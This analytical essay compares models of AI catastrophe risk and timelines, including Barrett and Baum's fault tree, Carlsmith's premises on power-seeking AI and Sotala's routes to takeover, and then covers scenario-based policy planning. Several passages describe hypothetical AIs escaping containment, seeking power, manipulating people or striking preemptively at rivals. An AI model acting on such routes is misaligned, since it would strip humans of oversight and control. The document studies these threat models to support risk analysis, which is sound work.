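Barrett and Baum (2016) drew a fault tree for AI in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis*. The top event is a major global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence. It occurs if a self-improving AI gains a decisive strategic advantage over humanity and then acts unsafely. Each of these two events requires three conditions, so all six must hold.

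| Branch | Condition | Interventions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive advantage | Self-improvement can lead to superintelligence | None |
| Decisive advantage | People build a "seed AI" that can start the process | Boards that review risky research |
| Decisive advantage | Containment fails | Review boards, enhancing human abilities, confining the AI, using other AIs to restrain it |
| Unsafe actions | People fail to make its goals safe | Encouraging safety research |
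| Unsafe actions | The AI doesn't make its own goals safe | None |
| Unsafe actions | Nothing deters it | None |

OR gates appear further down, because a seed AI could have a new design, emulate a human brain or take some other form. Brain emulation has its own AND gate, because engineers would have to scan a brain, turn the scan into a digital model and run the model.

Arrows connect each intervention to the events it could influence. A separate arrow links a review board to each kind of seed AI project, because the board might easily stop a large laboratory project but do little about an AI that emerges from networks already in use.

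The gates help show how much an intervention could achieve. In the chain of six steps at 0.8, halving the probability of any one step halves the total, from 0.26 to 0.13. Halving the probability of one of the five routes at 0.1 reduces the total only from 0.41 to 0.38, because the other four are unchanged.

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, because many were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. They were also unsure about some of the gates. For example, developers could give a seed AI safe goals, goals that stay stable, openness to correction during takeoff, or some other protection. Nobody knew whether one of these measures would be enough or whether all four were necessary, so Barrett and Baum labelled the gate "AND/OR?".

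Suppose each of the four measures has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others. If any one measure is enough for safety, the chance that safety fails is 6%, because all four would have to fail. If all four are necessary, the chance is 94%, because any single failure would cause it. Finding out which case is true would matter much more than better estimates for the individual measures.

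Their description of containment has a similar problem. They write that it fails if limits on takeoff fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but then restate this as requiring both to fail. If each independently has a 50% chance of failing, the first version gives a 75% chance that containment fails and the second gives 25%. The second version makes more sense, since either barrier would stop the AI if it held.

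### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) assigned probabilities to a chain of premises to estimate the chance that advanced AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. The systems he considered outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

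| Premise | Chance if the earlier premises hold | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
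| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each of Carlsmith's percentages takes the earlier premises as true, so he doesn't have to assume that the premises are independent. He has doubts about the second premise mostly because collections of specialised systems might do the work instead, much as Drexler proposed. He gives the third only 40%, partly because a system only has to be safe in the situations it actually encounters, not in every imaginable one, and partly because he expects ordinary tests to reveal many problems before release. On the fifth, he notes that $1 trillion in damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less than humanity permanently losing control.

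He didn't put much weight on the exact figure. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, but moderate changes to the premises could account for it, since adding ten percentage points to each of the four middle ones raises the product from 5.1% to 10.4%.

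### Whether more steps make disaster look less likely

A common objection is that splitting a claim into many steps drives down the product of their probabilities. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to call anything 99% certain, even when it is. If six steps each have a true probability of 99% and a cautious forecaster gives each 90%, the forecaster's overall estimate is 53% instead of 94%. With 20 steps, the estimate is 12% instead of 82%.

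It is also hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Someone estimating Carlsmith's fifth premise has to picture a world in which AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage despite attempts to prevent it. They can easily slip back into thinking about today's world, where losing control seems much less likely.

Carlsmith acknowledges these risks, but replies that using fewer steps can hide how much has to happen. "AI takes over" sounds like one event, but it requires several. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he was already used to the six-premise version and had tried to keep his answers consistent. Giving the two versions to different groups of people would be more informative.

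Carlsmith also accepts the objection that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false. For example, researchers might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. The product of his probabilities is therefore a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and he would add a percentage point or two to allow for this.

Lifland, a forecaster who worked on *AI 2027*, makes a different criticism in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thinks Carlsmith may bias people towards low estimates of the risk by asking whether the world avoids catastrophe, rather than whether it reaches a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Reaching that state might take a long chain of successes. If it took three independent successes, each with a probability of 0.8, the chance of reaching it would be only 51%. The other 49%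 could include futures where the world has avoided catastrophe by 2070 but is still in danger.

### Many routes to disaster

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, argues that people focus too much on one story, in which a laboratory builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. He offers alternatives to each part of that story.

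The AI may not have to be superintelligent, because great skill at hacking, biological warfare or manipulating people could be enough. It may not have to escape either. A company might release it to keep up with competitors, or follow its advice so consistently that the AI is effectively in charge. It might also act before it is likely to win. If an AI expects a rival AI to act first, an attack with a poor chance of success may still be better for its goals than waiting. Several weak systems could each reason this way and do enormous damage before people contained them.

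Sotala has a good answer to critics who find the usual story far-fetched, since refuting one route leaves the others open. But the number of routes doesn't show how likely disaster is. People who hesitate to call a step 99% certain may also hesitate to give a vividly described route less than 1%. Giving 1% to each of fifty independent routes produces an estimate of a 39% chance of disaster, even if most of the routes are actually close to impossible.

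The routes also share causes. Suppose all five routes in the earlier example need an AI that seeks power, and there is a 20% chance that such an AI exists. If it does, each route works half the time. Every route still has a 10% chance, but the chance that at least one works is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5^5), or 19%, instead of 41%. One route can also lead into another. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes four ways for AI to gain a decisive advantage and notes that an AI that gradually gained power might later find a way to become far more capable.

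Sotala's argument and Carlsmith's estimate conflict less than they seem to. Each step in a chain can happen in several ways, so an AI may have to both get free and become powerful but have many ways to do each. Sotala and Carlsmith also count different outcomes. Sotala includes disasters that kill ten million people or more, while Carlsmith's figure covers only the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A total probability of 20% for Sotala's disasters therefore wouldn't contradict 5% for Carlsmith's.

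### Simulating many possible futures

Estimating when something will happen takes a different kind of model. The *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, simulates the automation of AI research. Each uncertain input, such as the future growth of computing, has a range of possible values, each with a probability. The computer draws one value for every input, calculates what would follow, and records when AI reaches certain milestones. Repeating this many times with new draws is called Monte Carlo simulation. The model's probability that AI reaches a milestone by a given date is the share of runs in which it does.

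Suppose, for example, that AI needs either 6 or 12 more doublings of its time horizon to automate coding, and that each doubling takes either 4 or 7 months. The four combinations give totals of 24, 42, 48 and 84 months. If the values are equally likely and unrelated, each total comes up in about a quarter of the simulation's runs. Running the simulation a million times would bring each share closer to exactly a quarter, but it wouldn't show whether 6 or 12 was correct.

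The real model has three stages. The first ends with an "automated coder", which can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. The second ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which also matches the best human at research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The third ends with superintelligence. In some simulations this last stage takes months, while in others progress stalls until more computing power becomes available.

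Lifland's forecast for the automation of coding gave a 10% chance by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. With his inputs, the model's median was late 2030, but he moved it later, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and for shortages of data, which the model leaves out. The range extends so far partly because growth in computing and research staff slows in later years, according to the AI Futures Project. A run of the model that misses the early dates can therefore reach automation decades later.

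### The assumptions that matter most

The forecast for coding depends heavily on how long a time horizon an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo wonders whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough or whether the coder would need a 100-year horizon. The longer horizon is 1,200 times the shorter one, or about ten more doublings. At seven months per doubling, the choice between them moves the forecast date by about six years.

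The shape of the trend matters about as much. The forecasters prefer a curve on which the time horizon doubles faster and faster, because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. A steady exponential trend moved Kokotajlo's date for automated coding five years later, to 2034. A steady trend at the faster recent pace of about four months per doubling gave 2030.

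After that, the results depend mostly on how quickly AI's research taste improves compared with how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In a simplified version where only taste improves, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes b times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take 26 years at the median b of 1.2, and just over three years at a b of 0.7. In 17% of simulations, b was below 0.7. Growth in computing makes the full model's results less extreme. Nobody has measured b directly, and the forecasters estimated how fast taste improves from how quickly AI had moved through the range of human performance on other measures.

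A model's range of dates also doesn't account for mistakes that affect every run. The group's earlier model, built for *AI 2027*, had a median date of January 2027 for a similar coding milestone, while the new one had December 2031. Updated estimates of the inputs, including slower growth in computing and staff, explain only about two of the five years. About two more came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding, partly because the old model had neglected diminishing returns and contained a bug. The remaining year came from including the computing that experiments need, which the old model had left out.

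Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to challenge the assumptions of influential models like this one and compare their predictions with events. The AI Futures Project's website helps by letting visitors change the model's inputs, but visitors can't use it to test factors the model leaves out.

### How the dates moved in 2026

By the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon was equivalent to an automated coder.

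The forecasters added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on AI revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up engineers. For the second, they subtracted 1 from the speed-up, so that no help counts as zero, and extrapolated the remainder. If the remainder doubles at each step, a speed-up of 1.5 grows to 2, then 3, then 5. The forecast dates moved only slightly earlier, but the forecasters were somewhat more confident in them because they no longer relied on a single measure.

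Three months later the dates moved much further. METR had estimated a 1.9-fold pace at Anthropic and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which implies a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. Even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

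This is a large change to base mainly on one estimate. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a pace from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. Applying the same 80% share gives a speed-up from AI of between 1.2 and 2.6 times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said METR's report "is missing too much" after Anthropic's redactions. Lifland and colleagues also published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

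Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He points out that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the dates a lot. He also wants plans that would work if it arrives in 2027 and plans that would work if it doesn't, which is sensible given how sensitive the forecast is.

### When one number stands for every design

None of these models represents differences in AI systems' goals in much detail. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, AI improves faster in some runs than in others, but the simulations don't model its goals, so a run that ends with an obedient superintelligence looks the same as one that ends with a scheming superintelligence. Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise is a single estimate for every relevant design that companies might build. Barrett and Baum distinguish several kinds of seed AI, and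 they note that one modelled partly on the brain might lack human motives and be harder to make safe. But their branch for unsafe goals is the same whichever kind people build. Sotala allows AIs to differ in their goals and in when they would turn against people, but he doesn't attach probabilities to the differences.

Multiplying the average probabilities of each step can give the wrong answer when an AI's design affects more than one step. Suppose developers are equally likely to build a cautious design or a reckless one. The cautious design has a 20% chance of seeking power and, if it does, a 20% chance of escaping control. For the reckless design, both figures are 80%. Each step then averages 50% across the two designs, and multiplying those averages gives a 25% chance that the AI seeks power and escapes control. Multiplying the steps for each design first gives 4% and 64%, which average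 to the correct figure of 34%.

Carlsmith's method gives the right answer only if the forecaster adjusts the probability of the later step. An AI that has sought power is probably the reckless design, so its chance of escaping control is 68% rather than 50%. Few people would make that adjustment without first listing the designs.

The 34% also applies only if developers build just one of the two designs. If both are in use and behave independently, the risk would be 65%. A regulator who sees only the 34% can't tell that keeping the reckless design off the market would reduce the risk to 4%.

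A modeller could avoid these problems by starting with the possible designs and estimating every later step separately for each. Tests like AISI's could supply some of the numbers for present systems, but nearly all the numbers for systems that don't exist yet would be guesses. With five designs and six steps, the modeller would have to make up to 30 guesses instead of six.

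## Using scenarios to choose policies

Officials have to choose policies before they know which scenario will happen, and no probability model can yet predict this reliably. GO-Science has five scenarios and advises officials to stress-test each policy against all of them. For each scenario, they ask what would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to start, stop or change today to keep it working. But a policy that does well in one scenario often does badly in another, so officials also need a way to weigh the results.

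### A worked example

Suppose a government can wait, prepare moderately or prepare fully. Moderate preparation might mean hiring people who can test new AI systems and planning for sudden job losses. Full preparation might add strict licensing and a large fund for displaced workers. The table gives each policy an invented score in three scenarios, where a higher score means a better outcome. The number in brackets is the policy's regret, which is how far its score falls short of the best score in that scenario.

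| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Fast progress | Largest regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 (0) | 4 (3) | 0 (9) | 9 | 8.6 |
| Prepare moderately | 7 (3) | 7 (0) | 5 (4) | 4 | 6.9 |
| Prepare fully | 3 (7) | 6 (1) | 9 (0) | 7 | 3.75 |

The rule of least regret picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is moderate preparation. Expected value multiplies a policy's score in each scenario by the probability of that scenario and adds up the results. If slow progress has a probability of 0.8, continued progress 0.15 and fast progress 0.05, this rule picks waiting. The two rules disagree because least regret ignores probabilities, so the 5% scenario counts as much as the 80% one.

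Least regret suits a government that doesn't trust its own probabilities, but adding a new option can change which of the old ones it selects, even if the government won't adopt the new one. Suppose somebody proposes a crash programme that would score 0, 2 and 14. The largest regrets are now 14 for waiting, 9 for moderate preparation, 7 for full preparation and 10 for the crash programme. The rule switches to full preparation, although none of the original scores has changed. Choosing by expected value avoids this problem because a new option doesn't change the expected values of the old ones.

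People will also disagree about the scores. Sarma and colleagues discuss the common argument that governments should plan for early AGI because preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. The harm from preparing too little, such as a dangerous system released without safeguards, would be easy to see, but the harm from preparing too much is easy to overlook because nobody can count the innovations that researchers never pursued. A team that scores policies by imagining what could go wrong may therefore score full preparation too highly.

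### Whether scenarios should come with probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities for the OECD's scenarios because they think the uncertainty is too great. The experts they consulted disagreed widely and had little confidence in their own predictions. GO-Science also treats likelihoods as outside the scope of its report. It argues that collecting more data or calculating probabilities can't resolve the uncertainty when even the range of possible outcomes is unknown.

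Past forecasts give some support to this caution. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed predictions. Assigning probabilities to the scenarios is also technically difficult, because probabilities add up to 100% only for outcomes that don't overlap, and GO-Science expects the real future to include elements of each of its scenarios.

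Forecasters can reply that a choice of policy implies weights anyway. In the table, waiting has a higher expected value than moderate preparation only if

3 × P(slow) > 3 × P(continued) + 5 × P(fast)

A government that waits is therefore acting as if slow progress is more likely than not. If fast progress is the only alternative, it is acting as if the chance of slow progress is above 62.5%. An official who argues for waiting because nobody can estimate the probability is still relying on an unstated one.

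This is a good reply to people who treat waiting as neutral, but a choice can't be used to infer exact probabilities. Moderate preparation, for example, is best if the three scenarios are equally likely, but also under many other sets of probabilities. A government might also decide not to choose by expected value. Even then, it has to decide which scenarios to include, and leaving one out amounts to giving it no weight. If it left out the fast scenario, for example, waiting and moderate preparation would tie for least regret.

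Some planners do publish probabilities. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026) gives a 5% chance that AI progress reaches a plateau over the next 36 months, a 50% chance that it continues at its recent pace and a 45% chance that it accelerates. The institute defines these scenarios so that exactly one will be closest to what happens. If we treat the plateau as slow progress and apply these probabilities to the invented table, full preparation scores highest at 7.2, followed by moderate preparation at 6.1 and waiting at 2.5.

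The institute also sorts 33 possible measures by the futures in which they would be worthwhile. It calls 20 "no-regret", meaning worth doing in all three futures. Five, including emergency taxes and plans for sudden unemployment, are only for accelerated progress. The "no-regret" label seems too generous, since the 20 include ambitious research into new AI architectures, and taxpayers could well regret paying for that research if it failed.

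On balance, rough probabilities for a few non-overlapping groups of scenarios are better than none. GO-Science's grouping, in which progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030, would work well. Readers who disagreed with the numbers could replace them and see whether the best policy changed. If the same policy was best under every plausible set of numbers, they wouldn't need to settle the disagreement.

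### Testing a plan in hundreds of futures

Robust decision making applies this idea on a much larger scale. It starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which the plan fails. Lempert and Popper trace the method to work at RAND in the early 1990s on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) ask which actions today fit our long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring.

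*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) shows how this worked for a water agency in Southern California. In 2005 the agency planned to use 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, but it hadn't considered climate change. RAND built a computer model and tested the plan in 200 futures with different assumptions about the climate, costs and the agency's ability to meet its targets. The plan failed in about 120 of them, meaning that its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate.

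The analysts then looked for what the failures had in common. Only a combination of three of the six uncertainties led to the high costs. Rain and snowfall had to drop by at least 10%, the amount of water soaking into the ground had to drop by at least 3%, and climate change had to affect imported water more than expected. The agency now knew what to guard against, and its customers, some of whom doubted climate change altogether, didn't have to agree on how likely it was.

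Finally, the analysts revised the plan and tested it again. They kept the same early investments but had the agency compare supply with demand every five years and take corrective action if the gap passed a set threshold. This change alone reduced the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and stored more water from wet years. This version had 25 failures. Adopting every proposed improvement would have removed nearly all the failures but been harder to carry out.

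The same method can expose an assumption that determines the answer. In 2007 the US Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance would cost taxpayers money. They had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied that assumption and 16 others, and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money under a very wide range of plausible assumptions. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking what we would need to believe to prefer one option to another, which is how the inequality for waiting works.

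This would be much harder to do for AI policy as a whole. The analysts could adapt an existing tool for modelling water systems, but nobody has a comparable model of how licensing would affect the behaviour of a misaligned superintelligence. Running more simulations wouldn't make up for the lack of a model, even as many as the 24,000 in a Colorado River study that Lempert (2016) describes. The method looks more promising for narrower questions, such as how large a retraining fund should be.

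AI policy could still borrow the most successful part of the water plan, its commitment to check and adjust. In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) describe a climate policy with a "safety valve" that ensures emissions fall but stops the cost from getting too high. Similarly, a law on testing AI could set stricter requirements for systems above a certain level of capability, and relax them if the tests proved expensive and found nothing.

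### Warning signs

A plan that adjusts needs warning signs, observations that help to show which scenario is unfolding. A sign is informative if it is much more likely in some scenarios than in others. Suppose an AI completes a three-week software project on its own, and the chance of seeing this by now was 10% under slow progress, 60% under continued progress and 90% under fast progress. A government that initially gave these scenarios probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% should update them to about 37%, 42% and 21%. With the new probabilities, moderate preparation would have the highest expected value in the invented table, at 6.6, and the expected value of waiting would fall to 5.4.

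Sarma and colleagues propose revising the assumption that AGI is a long way off if AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. How close AI seems to either threshold depends on which published measurements are used.

| Trigger | Measurement in 2026 | Reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Software projects of several weeks | METR, February: tasks of 12 hours, with 50% success | No, since two working weeks are 80 hours |
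| Over half of AI research automated | Anthropic, August: Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development work | No |
| Over half of AI research automated | OpenAI, October: agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own | Almost, for short tasks |
| Over half of AI research automated | Anthropic, May: Claude writes over 80% of the code the company adopts | Yes, if writing code is what counts |

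GO-Science mentions early signs that the 12-hour figure could rise to weeks. Reaching 80 hours, or two 40-hour work weeks, would take about 2.7 doublings. That would happen in September 2027 at seven months per doubling, or in January 2027 at the faster recent pace of about four months. METR might have trouble confirming it, because it said in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using.

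The first trigger also doesn't specify a success rate. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of completing at least one of 20 projects, so a company could announce a success long before anyone could rely on the agent. The second trigger is even less clear, because it depends on what counts as research. The companies also produce these figures themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much work Claude led. Sarma and colleagues add that more automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace of progress, in which case passing 50% wouldn't mean progress was accelerating.

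Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests that their designers expected to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They want triggers to prompt a reassessment, because the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully anticipate. But if a trigger leads only to another discussion, officials may ignore it as they ignored the exams. To prevent this, officials could decide in advance who has to meet, how soon, and which draft measures they will vote on.

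The signs that governments need to watch for depend on the policy. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a security problem as soon as it exists, so Sarma and colleagues want governments to test models for such abilities before release. Governments can base help for displaced workers on actual job losses, but retraining programmes and benefits take years to set up, so governments have to start building them before the losses occur.

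A sign can also become unreliable. The appliedAI Institute counts a score above 95% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, as one sign of accelerated progress. But in February OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 difficult problems in the "Verified" version of the test and found flaws in at least 59.4% of them that could make correct solutions fail. That is about 82 of the version's 500 problems, so an AI that solved every problem correctly might score only about 84%. A score above 95% could mean that the AI had seen the answers during training.

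### Whether scenarios improve judgement

Scenarios can distort people's sense of what is likely. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts work through scenarios for how political events might turn out. The experts then gave the outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 1. Each scenario made its outcome easier to imagine, and the experts didn't lower the other probabilities to compensate. The effect was stronger among open-minded experts, who were otherwise the better forecasters.

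Other studies found a benefit. In experiments that the decision researcher Paul Schoemaker published in 1993, people gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working through scenarios. This is useful because people's ranges are usually too narrow, and forecasts about AI have had the same problem. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and skilled generalist forecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The actual result on MATH was far towards the high end of what they had thought possible.

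These findings are compatible because scenarios lead people to take neglected outcomes more seriously, which helps those who were too sure of one future but can harm those who had already considered several. Officials can get the benefit and limit the harm by reading the scenarios first and then assigning probabilities that must add up to 100%.

There is much less evidence about AI scenarios in use. GO-Science says departments across the UK government have used its earlier set to stress-test policies and that the set is in regular demand. This does not show that officials made better decisions with the scenarios.

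*AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, draws on a full-day exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. It urges governments to assess and address the most challenging scenarios immediately, and describes its findings as preliminary. In the invented table, planning only for the fast scenario would mean full preparation, however unlikely it was. But CIGI argues that its challenging scenarios are becoming more plausible, so its advice depends partly on how likely it judges them to be.

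A government could test whether AI scenarios help by giving some policy teams a set of scenarios and similar teams only the evidence behind them. A few years later, it could compare how well the two groups' plans had worked.

### How publishing a scenario can change the outcome

Publishing a scenario or forecast can make it more likely to come true. Moore's Law began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. The industry then used it to plan research and investment, and companies expected to fall behind if they didn't keep up. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts of rapid AI progress could have the same effect by attracting money and researchers.

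A warning can have the opposite effect. Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance if nobody publishes a warning, and each percentage point in the published forecast leads people to take precautions that reduce the risk by 0.6 points. If the published probability is f, the actual risk is

actual risk = 0.4 − 0.6f

If a forecaster publishes 40%, people react and the risk falls to 16%, which makes the forecast too high. The only forecast that remains correct after publication is 25%, because 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25. But publishing 25% would leave people in more danger than publishing 40%, so a forecaster who wants to be accurate would publish a different number from one who wants to prevent the disaster.

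Forecasters can avoid much of this conflict by making conditional forecasts, such as a 40% risk if the government does nothing and 16% if it requires certain precautions. Sarma and colleagues recommend this approach. GO-Science's scenarios are partly conditional already, since they assume no new action by the UK government. If the government acts on them and events turn out better, that won't show the scenarios were wrong.
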